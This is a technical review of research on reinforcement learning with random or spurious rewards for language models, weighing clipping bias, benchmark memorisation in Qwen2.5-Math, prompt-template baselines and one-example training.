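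Across repeats with different random seeds, the runs with clipping improved consistently. Without clipping, accuracy drifted far up in some runs and down in others, and a few ended with high scores. In the runs with one update per batch, accuracy stayed within a narrow range.

Those stable runs may not have trained for long enough to improve, which weakens them as evidence. They made one update per step, an eighth as many as the main experiment, for a total of 650 updates in 650 steps. The main experiment had made 1,200 updates by step 150, when the gain was 15.6 points. The runs without the clipping rule had the full number of updates, and some of them improved. The ablation therefore suggests that clipping made the gain more reliable in this setup, but it doesn't show that a gain requires clipping.

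In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the mechanism a conjecture and left its details to future work. By February 2026, they had made it one of the main claims in their abstract, where they wrote that GRPO has a clipping bias that "can amplify" behaviors learned in pretraining. That wording would still be true if the bias were too small to account for the 21-point gain. In their plain-language summary for ICML, they go further and attribute the gains to this bias.

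### Is the bias large enough?

Chen and colleagues had disputed the explanation in December 2025. They separate the clipped objective for a response of *L* tokens into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction made by the upper limit:

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \rho_t A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1+\varepsilon} (1 + \varepsilon - \rho_t)\,A$$

Chen and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the typical size of *N* relative to *C*. With the settings from their training runs, including responses of 4,096 tokens and groups of 16, *N* is at least 17 times as large as *C*. The correction is small because clipping is rare. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They conclude that the bias is too small to be a meaningful learning signal.

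The comparison is weak because *N* is noise that averages to zero under random rewards, while a bias can keep pointing the same way. The sum of random pushes grows with the square root of their number, whereas the sum of identical pushes grows in direct proportion to it. If the bias were one-seventeenth the size of the noise and its direction never changed, its accumulated effect would match that of the noise after 17², or 289, updates. Shao and colleagues' 300 steps contained 2,400 updates. A bound on the bias's size alone therefore can't rule out the clipping explanation, but this arithmetic doesn't establish it either, because the true ratio may be much larger than 17 and the direction surely varies.

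Chen and colleagues posed a more direct challenge by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping, using Shao and colleagues' learning rate, batch size, group size and clip range. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which is close to the opposite of the earlier results.

They also tightened the clip range to 0.15 and then to 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones all converged to about 70% accuracy on MATH-500, regardless of the clip range. If clipping drove the gain, its strength would probably matter, although the successful runs may all have reached the limit of what such training can do for this model. With groups of 8 instead of 16, most runs improved, but less steadily.

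It isn't clear why the two groups got such different results. Chen and colleagues write that the earlier study left out the standard instruction to put the final answer in a box, which could have changed the starting score. But Shao and colleagues describe using Qwen's default prompt, which contains that instruction. The difference could also be due to chance, since both groups compared small numbers of runs that varied widely.

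### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues find that clipping affects entropy rather than accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

The rise is surprising, because an average push of zero would seem to leave entropy where it was. To explain it, they work out the expected change in entropy *H* after one unclipped update. For a model that chooses between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, and a small step size η, it is

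$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\,\frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\;\eta^2 \left[\,1 + (1 - 2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\right]$$

Entropy falls when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, where the bracket is positive, and rises outside that range, where the bracket is negative. An evenly split model already has the highest possible entropy, so a push in either direction lowers it. A model at 0.95 has little room to go higher, so a push toward the middle moves it further than a push away from it.

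This is a second way for a random reward to change a model, because weight updates that cancel out on average can still change the model's behavior. The researchers estimated the same quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, with 64 responses to each. On 358 of the questions, it had the sign that predicts rising entropy, which fits what they saw in training.

Clipping could still explain the gains indirectly if it lowered entropy and lower entropy caused better answers. Chen and colleagues argue against this using results from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME exams. The model's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data, with little real improvement. Entropy fell in one clipped run while performance got worse, and it rose in one unclipped run while performance improved.

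These examples show that entropy and accuracy can change independently. Concentrating probability on the most likely answer still helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, as in the earlier example of sharpening. Chen and colleagues accept this. They treat clipping's effect on entropy as a way to stabilize training, and say its usefulness depends on the model and the questions.

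### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues offer another account of who benefits, based on how much harm random grading does. Suppose *n* of the *G* responses to a question are right. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and add up the results for the right responses. With correct grading, the total is *n*(1 − *n*/*G*). With coin flips it is usually lower, and the shortfall Δ has

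$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 8 right responses out of 16, the average shortfall is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 right, the average falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66. The researchers also prove that once more than half of the responses are right, rewards for wrong answers account for a shrinking share of the damage. They conclude that stronger models lose less to random grading and are therefore more likely to improve.

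The formulas explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but something else must make it rise. The average shortfall equals the total advantage that right responses get under correct grading, so their average advantage is zero when rewards are coin flips, whether the model is strong or weak. The formulas are also symmetric, so a model with 2 right responses out of 16 has the same average shortfall as one with 14.

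The experiments do show gains in strong models, including some outside the Qwen2.5-Math series:

| Model | Training questions | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | Much smaller gains than the 7B model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with clipping | DeepScaleR | Gains comparable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without clipping | DeepScaleR | 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then a sharp drop |
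| R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, with clipping | Past AIME papers | Steady gains early in training |

Shao and colleagues also used DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, for training. The sharp drop came around step 150, when the updates became enormous. Clipping is meant to prevent this instability, which limits how far anyone can test these models without clipping.

Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence that random rewards can help models other than Qwen2.5-Math. This goes beyond the results of Shao and colleagues, who found that random rewards had no effect on the Llama models or made them worse. But neither of the new models is a base model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by its much larger R1 model. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5, so it hardly counts as a separate family. The gains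 in both models could come from abilities learned in post-training, so they are poor evidence about what pretraining alone produces. Chen and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether the Llama model's predecessors had seen MATH-500, so its gains could also come from memorized answers.

### Algorithms that ignore the coin

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, varied the algorithm instead of the clip range, comparing four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with questions from MATH. RLOO and REBEL closely follow the true policy gradient, the direction that would raise the average reward. PPO and GRPO depart from it because they use shortcuts such as clipping. When rewards are random, no direction raises the average reward.

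RLOO, for example, compares each response's reward with the average of the other responses' rewards:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

It doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation. RLOO and REBEL improved the model's accuracy with correct rewards but left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably with random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

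Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms without language, on a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, did not. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain this drift, since the advantages in each group still add up to zero, so clipping is the likely cause. Although Oertell and colleagues are skeptical of the gains, their toy problem supports Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO favors what is already likely.

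Chen and colleagues say that Oertell's team also blames the reported gains on problems with evaluation. Chen's team warns against comparing the studies directly, because Oertell's team used one-fifth the learning rate, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which might help explain why RLOO and REBEL stayed flat. If all four algorithms had the same settings, though, it can't explain why GRPO didn't stay flat.

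Other experiments with uninformative rewards have mostly found no learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a code generation experiment in which training made no progress when the reward's *J* was zero. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions. The model still reached 72% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions reversed, but it learned nothing at 50%. In a third, researchers trained a model on noisy rewards without clipping, and restoring the clipping rule raised the score by about 6 points. The gain could come from either the stability that Chen and colleagues emphasize or the bias that Shao and colleagues describe.

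### What would settle the question

The three groups agree that a coin-flip reward gives every response an average advantage of zero, and that a single run can still change a model a lot. They also have similar evidence that GRPO with clipping makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. Shao and colleagues saw token probabilities rise, Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall, and Oertell and colleagues saw the model drift toward the more likely option. The groups disagree about whether this effect raises math scores.

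To find out, someone could train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping, keeping the prompt, questions and number of updates the same. The explanations predict different averages over many runs:

| Explanation | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens habits that happen to be good | Rises | Stays level |
| A strong enough model gains from random updates in general | Rises | Rises |
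| The gains are chance movements | Stays level | Stays level |

The comparison would need far more runs than anyone has reported. If final scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a 10-point difference between two sets of six runs would be less than two standard errors. With 25 runs in each set, the same difference would be about 3.5 standard errors. The researchers would also have to fix the stopping point in advance and report every run, since the best run alone could make a chance gain look like an effect of the method.

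Training once with only the upper clipping limit and once with only the lower would test the clipping explanation more closely. If the explanation is right, the gain should appear only in the run with the upper limit.

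## Whether the gains are memorised answers or a low starting score

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included the MATH-500 questions and answers, training on random rewards may have raised its score by making it reproduce memorised answers more often. Alternatively, the prompt in the original experiment may have lowered the model's starting score, so that training only reversed this effect. Both explanations could be true.

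### Finishing questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued for the memorization explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025, later revised). They gave models only the beginning of each benchmark question and let them continue it. A model that has never seen a question is unlikely to guess its exact ending.

One MATH-500 question is "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

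The researchers recorded how often a continuation matched the missing text exactly and how often it contained the right answer. The table shows these percentages for models given the first 60% of each question. The last column gives Qwen's accuracy on complete questions.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, exact ending | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact ending | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer to the complete question |
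|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 0 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Minerva Math | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen reproduced no endings from either when given 60% of each question. When given 80%, it reproduced 16.7% of the AIME 2025 endings and 5% of the LiveMathBench ones, but Llama reproduced 10% and 5%, so a model can sometimes guess a short ending. On AIME 2024, Qwen answered four of the 30 questions correctly when given the full text and four when given only 40% of it, which is hard to explain without memorization.

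Some of the other comparisons are less informative about whether a model remembers answers, because the model rarely answered correctly even when it saw the whole question. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions correctly, and only 1.6% of the complete ones under the same conditions. Qwen answered 2% of the incomplete LiveMathBench questions correctly, and only 7% of the complete ones. The exact endings are better evidence because a model can reproduce a question's ending without solving anything.

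A model can also guess the answers to some incomplete questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does answer questions, got 43.6% of MATH-500 right when given the complete questions and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each. Guessing might therefore account for some of Qwen's 53.6%, but not most.

A model may have seen the questions in training even if it rarely reproduces their endings exactly. Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the endings of 43.6% of MATH-500 questions, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B reproduced 7.4%. Post-training evidently makes a model less likely to continue a question, even if it has still memorised the text.

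The test makes it very likely that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included these questions, probably with worked solutions. But the model could already recall the answers before any reinforcement learning, so the test alone can't show that random rewards work by improving recall.

### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues next tried random rewards on questions that could not have leaked. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, a collection they call RandomCalculation. It takes whole numbers up to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One problem with five steps is

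$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

and its answer is about 8586.000365.

A model would rarely get every decimal right, so a reward of 1 for an exact match would almost never occur. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. For an answer *a* when the correct value is *b*, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

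where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1, an answer of 8587 earns about 0.50, and an answer of 0 earns nothing. An answer that is 10% too high still earns 0.45.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, in separate runs, on 700 ten-step problems, with another 300 of each kind for testing:

- With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Its average reward rose above what the untrained model would have earned if the researchers had kept only its best answer out of 16.
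- With random rewards, or rewards for the model's own common mistakes, training was unstable. The model gained a little on five-step problems, and this gain faded on ten-step ones.
- With inverted rewards, which are high when the answer is bad, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's mathematical ability can't explain its gains on MATH-500, because an able model should have improved here too.

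That conclusion assumes that the two tests require the same skills. On a MATH-500 question, the model must choose a method, and much of the gain from random rewards came on questions where Qwen switched from prose to code. In RandomCalculation, the steps are set by the expression, and the hard part is carrying long decimals through them without error. Copying the expression into Python doesn't make it easier to evaluate unless the code is run. If random rewards elicit better methods, they should do little for such problems, so both explanations predict this result.

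The comparison between rewards was also uneven. The correct reward gave credit for getting closer to the answer, whereas the random reward was a coin flip. This difference matters more for the apparent size of the correct reward's advantage than for the null result.

Wu and colleagues also found that the model's responses before and after random-reward training overlapped more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on five-step arithmetic (0.25). The model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, and lower, more scattered probabilities to the numbers in its answers to ten-step problems. The researchers argue that clipping makes likely numbers even more likely, and that on MATH-500 these numbers are memorized answers.

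Both observations would also fit if MATH-500 were easier for the model, because it would be confident about numbers it can work out reliably and its solutions would vary less. Training on one- or two-step problems would help separate the explanations, since the model should be confident there without having memorized anything, but the researchers trained only on problems with five and ten steps.

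### Gains on questions that did not leak

*Mirage or Method?* reports the most direct evidence against memorization as a full explanation. It uses KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. In the Operation part, the model must apply an unfamiliar mathematical operation defined in each problem. Qwen2.5-7B did not reproduce the ending of any question, even after seeing 80% of it. Training with random rewards on a different set of logic puzzles still raised its Operation score from 27.2% to 53.6%. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score to 60.8%, and rewarding correct answers raised it to 82.4%.

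Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved on these problems too, from 60.4% to 69.2% with random rewards, although the same kind of reward lowered its MATH-500 score. A leak of mathematics benchmarks into Qwen's pretraining data can't explain either result.

A low starting score could still explain the gains on the Operation problems. Before training, the most common answer in 16 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B was right on 46.0% of them, so the model could already do much better than its starting score of 27.2%. Results were less consistent on the counterfactual questions in another part of KOR-Bench, which Qwen also showed no sign of having seen. Random rewards raised its score there from 17.2% to 30.8%, but rewards for incorrect answers lowered it to 12.8%.

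Mao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with other models. They generated new arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, and some runs with random rewards greatly improved the scores of both OLMo-2 and OLMo-3-7B on them. OLMo-2 also improved on questions about invented facts, whose answers no pretraining data could contain. But the gains were unreliable. Across the twelve OLMo-2 checkpoints they tested from later in its training, the average change on the word problems ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

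Chen and colleagues defend their random-reward results by noting that none of their training datasets is among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This doesn't address the main concern, because the model could have memorized the test questions regardless of which datasets they trained it on.

Random rewards can therefore help even without a leak. But the small gains on AIME 2025 suggest that a leak accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500.

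### Looking for the memory inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves memorized answers. They compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers together. For Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from question to memorised answer. However, a model's perplexity on the right answer also falls when it gets better at working that answer out.

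The more telling experiments changed the network's weights. On MATH-500 questions that Yan and colleagues classified as leaked, the original model scored 78% and the trained one 98%. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model, its score fell to 86%. Doing the same to layers 21 and 22 lowered it by only six points. Such changes made no difference on LiveMathBench. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to the result.

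The study's weak point is its criterion for leaked questions, which counts any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions on which the model had found a better method or stopped repeating itself. LiveMathBench is also a limited control, because the model had improved only slightly there and so had little improvement to lose.

Whether Minerva Math counts as contaminated depends on the definition. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated, and restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on its supposedly leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the ending of only one of the benchmark's 272 questions. Either the model remembers the answers without the wording, or these layers contribute something besides memorised answers.

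A later, more selective test in the same paper used a detector trained on the activity of layer 19. Whenever the detector flagged a question as leaked, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. It flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer correctly through training, it flagged 79, and the model then got 19 of them wrong.

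Those 19 questions are good evidence that part of the gain depends on something specific to the older benchmark, but the model still answered the other 109 correctly. Halving the neurons' activity may not block retrieval completely, so memory's role could be larger than 15%. Even so, this result falls far short of showing that memory explains most of the gain.

### How the prompt lowers the starting score

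A chat template surrounds a question with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Models learn to expect these markers during post-training, which a base model has not had. Wu and colleagues measured how much the official template affects the Qwen models' performance on MATH-500, always selecting the most likely next token.

| Model | With the template | Without it |
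|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Removing the template raises the base model's score by 21.6 points, about as much as Shao and colleagues gained with random rewards. They measured their starting score of 49.4% with Qwen's official default prompt. The next table compares both starting scores with their results after 300 steps.

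| Reward | Final score | Change from 49.4% | Difference from 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% | +24.1 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −9.0 |

With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the model trained on random rewards did about as well as the untrained model without a template. Only training with rewards based on correct answers or majority votes raised the score clearly above that level. The scores come from two groups, but their results with the official prompt differ by only about a point. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their own training runs, where most of the apparent gain only returned the model to the score it already had without the template.

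The Instruct model is a useful check because it handles the template well and so has no such loss to recover. Spurious rewards barely improved it, but its score was already above 80%, which left it less room to improve.

The template affects how well the model recalls memorised answers, as well as how well it solves problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw 60% of each MATH-500 question, it gave the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template but only 20.2% with it. Training that made the model behave as if the template were absent would also restore this recall.

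However, the template also hurts accuracy on questions the model can't have memorized. Average accuracy over 16 attempts fell from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench and from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025. These losses are proportionally larger than the fall from 68.5% to 48.8% on MATH-500. So overcoming the template's effect could raise a score even if no test question had leaked.

### Filler text and other baselines

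Shao and colleagues, the Spurious Rewards team, also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score by putting the question in a prompt made of lorem ipsum, meaningless placeholder text. They report in a blog post that this "spurious prompt" raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, to about 69%, without any training. It beat every established prompt they tried.

The filler contains no mathematics or hints about how to solve a problem, yet it did better than telling the model to use Python. Much of that instruction's 15-point gain may therefore have come from moving away from the default prompt.

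The team reports that its findings about spurious rewards held across several prompts, which is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to one bad template. But for this model, an irrelevant change of prompt can shift the starting score almost as much as random-reward training does.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, three papers that used confidence as a reward, and one that trained on a single example. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official figures or with a standardized evaluation. Most of the starting scores were too low, and in several papers the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does under a standard evaluation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other groups' ordinary evaluations give about 64% on MATH-500. Against that baseline, random rewards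 added about 7 points instead of 21.

They list several mundane causes, such as unsuitable prompt formats, software that fails to read a correct answer, poor sampling settings and limits on response length. They concede that some of their comparisons are uneven, since Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts and the trained models often had no examples. But they argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

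A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, and the gain would then remain. To find out, researchers would have to test the model before and after training with each prompt, including the one that gives the untrained model its highest score. The table above compares one group's trained model with another group's baseline, which is only a substitute for that test.

If the low starting score explains the gain, the ability still came from the base model, but it was hardly hidden, since the model already shows it when given only the question. Random rewards would then have fixed a mismatch between the model and its prompt, which is a much smaller achievement than uncovering a hidden skill.

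### Random rewards as a check for leaks

If random rewards raise scores on memorized questions, a developer can use them to check whether test questions leaked into the training data. The Allen Institute for AI did this with its own models, according to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The team trained with random rewards as a negative control, where any improvement would have suggested a leak. The model did not improve on any benchmark.

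The check can give false alarms. Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards in unfinished versions of OLMo-3-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into the training data.

The spurious-reward test can also miss leaks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained from the base model that could finish more than half of the MATH-500 questions, but spurious rewards hardly changed its score. Runs can also stay flat by chance, since half of those that Mao and colleagues started from one OLMo-2 checkpoint showed no gain on average. A few flat runs are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. OLMo-2's pretraining data is public, so anyone can also search it for the test questions, which is a more direct check.

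### What a memorized answer is evidence of

If the model recalled memorised answers, we can still infer that the improvement came from the base model, because those answers were already in its weights. Memorisation does change what kind of ability the improvement reveals.

A model can answer the question about 2²⁴ by reasoning that *n* must divide 24 and counting the seven divisors greater than 1, or by remembering that the answer is 7. Both methods earn the same mark on the benchmark. If the question asked about 2³⁶, the correct answer would be 8, but a model that relied on memory would probably still answer 7.

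Shao and colleagues' altered question about base six was a test of this kind, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly for three new numbers before any reinforcement learning. So it can carry out at least some of the methods it writes down. But this was a single question, and the model could already answer it. To show that random rewards elicit reasoning, researchers would need to change the numbers in questions that the model answered correctly only after training, then test the model on the new versions both before and after training.

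Shao and colleagues first presented their results as further evidence that reinforcement learning triggers reasoning abilities already latent in the base model. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they write that random rewards can produce gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". On MATH-500, the evidence supports the narrower claim that many of the right answers were latent in the model. The gain doesn't show that the ability to work them out was also latent.

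## Which base models improve, and why

Memorized answers and an unsuitable prompt may explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500 with random rewards. They don't explain why weak signals can help on problems that never leaked, or why Llama models often gain little even from correct answers. To find the cause, some researchers have given several models the same signal, while others have changed a model beforehand to see whether it responded differently.

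### Training on a single problem

*DeepSeekMath* and most later studies used thousands of problems, but *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* used one. Its main example is a problem about wind on a sail, in which the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The researchers copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, so every training step used 1,024 attempts at it.

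Training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 22.4% to 40.2%, while training on 1,209 problems raised it to 42.8%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on a single geometry problem raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on the full set.

The sail problem can't have taught the smaller model much mathematics, because it could already solve the problem. Before training, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Yet its scores improved in every area of MATH-500, not just algebra, and kept rising after it was getting the training problem right almost every time. By step 1,860, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish, but it scored 74% on MATH-500 and its answers there still read normally.

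One correct example is a weak signal because it gives the answer to only one question, but it isn't spurious because the reward still depends on getting that answer right. To test how much correctness matters, the researchers changed the sail problem's label. They also removed the reward and kept only an entropy bonus, a training term that favors varied output. The table shows the best MATH-500 score that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached in each run.

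| Label for the sail problem | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the dataset's slightly inaccurate answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| An absurdly large number that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only the entropy bonus and the usual regularization | 65.4% |

About 29 points of the 39-point gain came without any label, and the original label added about nine more. Training on a wrong answer the model could learn to give did more harm than training on an absurd number it would never give, because the absurd number never earned a reward and only the entropy bonus affected training. Each score is the run's best on the test itself, which favors every run, but the gaps between runs are large.

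The entropy bonus and the confidence rewards that Agarwal and colleagues used push the model in opposite directions, yet both raised scores. Perhaps almost any early push disrupts a faulty way of answering. For example, when asked to find the roots of an equation, the untrained 1.5B model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. The researchers attribute much of the gain, with one example or with many, to corrected formatting, though they find that the sail problem added something beyond that.

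### The same example on ten models

Shao and colleagues trained ten models on the sail problem for 100 steps. As with TTRL, the Qwen models improved and most of the Llama and OLMo models did not. In their setup, training on this one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points to 75.4%, compared with a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards. The untrained model scored only about three points below that 75.4% when it was tested without the chat template.

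The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models, because the original researchers chose the sail problem by watching how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on each problem varied during training. They suggest that other models may need other examples. A model that never gives the labeled answer, for instance, would gain nothing from the example. Shao and colleagues also left out the entropy bonus. They note that their Qwen2.5-7B reached only 54.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.2% for the original team's version, so the setup can matter a great deal even within the Qwen family.

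The original study also included a Llama model. Training on the sail problem alone raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2%. Ten steps with only the entropy bonus raised it to 47.8%. The model gained little from any of these runs, which suggests that a weak training signal was not the main reason for its small gains.

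### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Mirage or Method?* proposes that what matters is the match between model and task, which its researchers call model-task alignment and measure with pass@k. They sample *n* responses to a question, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

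With 2 correct responses out of 16, for example, pass@8 is about 77%. The researchers average this over all the questions in a benchmark.

By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B was strong at mathematics and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was weak. Both models were strong on KOR-Bench's Operation problems and weak on SynLogic, a collection of computer-generated logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | One example | TTRL | Correct answers |
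|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 62.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The Llama rows are the best evidence that model family alone does not explain which models improve. Training on one example gave the same Llama model no gain in mathematics but nearly nine points on Operation. On SynLogic, only correct answers produced a large gain for either model, which shows the limits of weak signals.

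Qwen gained almost nine points on SynLogic from random rewards, and Llama gained about as much on MATH-500 from TTRL, even though the researchers class both pairings as weak. Part of Qwen's improvement in mathematics may also be recovery from a bad prompt, since its starting score on MATH-500 is about as low as its score with the official chat template.

The researchers also trained models only on their incorrect responses, to make those responses less likely. Qwen still reached 68.7% on MATH-500 but stayed at 1.5% on SynLogic. Training only on correct responses raised its SynLogic score to 24.8%. Making incorrect responses less likely makes the model's other possible responses more likely, which helps only if correct ones already make up much of the rest.

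Training on a single logic puzzle had a narrower effect than training on a single math problem. When the model could already solve the puzzle in 1 or 5 of 16 attempts, it soon learned to solve it reliably and improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. In the one-example study, training on a geometry problem also improved performance in algebra and number theory. This broader improvement suggests that the example changed how the model used abilities it already had.

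### Giving Llama better habits

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, changed one thing about Llama and then repeated the training. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

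Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B both started with low scores. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning with correct rewards, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses:

- Verification means checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking means abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into steps.
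- Backward chaining means working back from the target.

Before any training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. Its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama by fine-tuning it on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming it with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler as long as Claude's solutions, left its score at 30–35%, so longer responses alone can't explain the improvement.

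Priming worked equally well when every solution in the primer reached a wrong answer. Llama evidently learned a way of searching from the primer, then learned from the later rewards to tell when a search had succeeded. This supports one of Shao and colleagues' explanations for the gains from incorrect labels, which is that a response can contain a useful method even if its answer is wrong.

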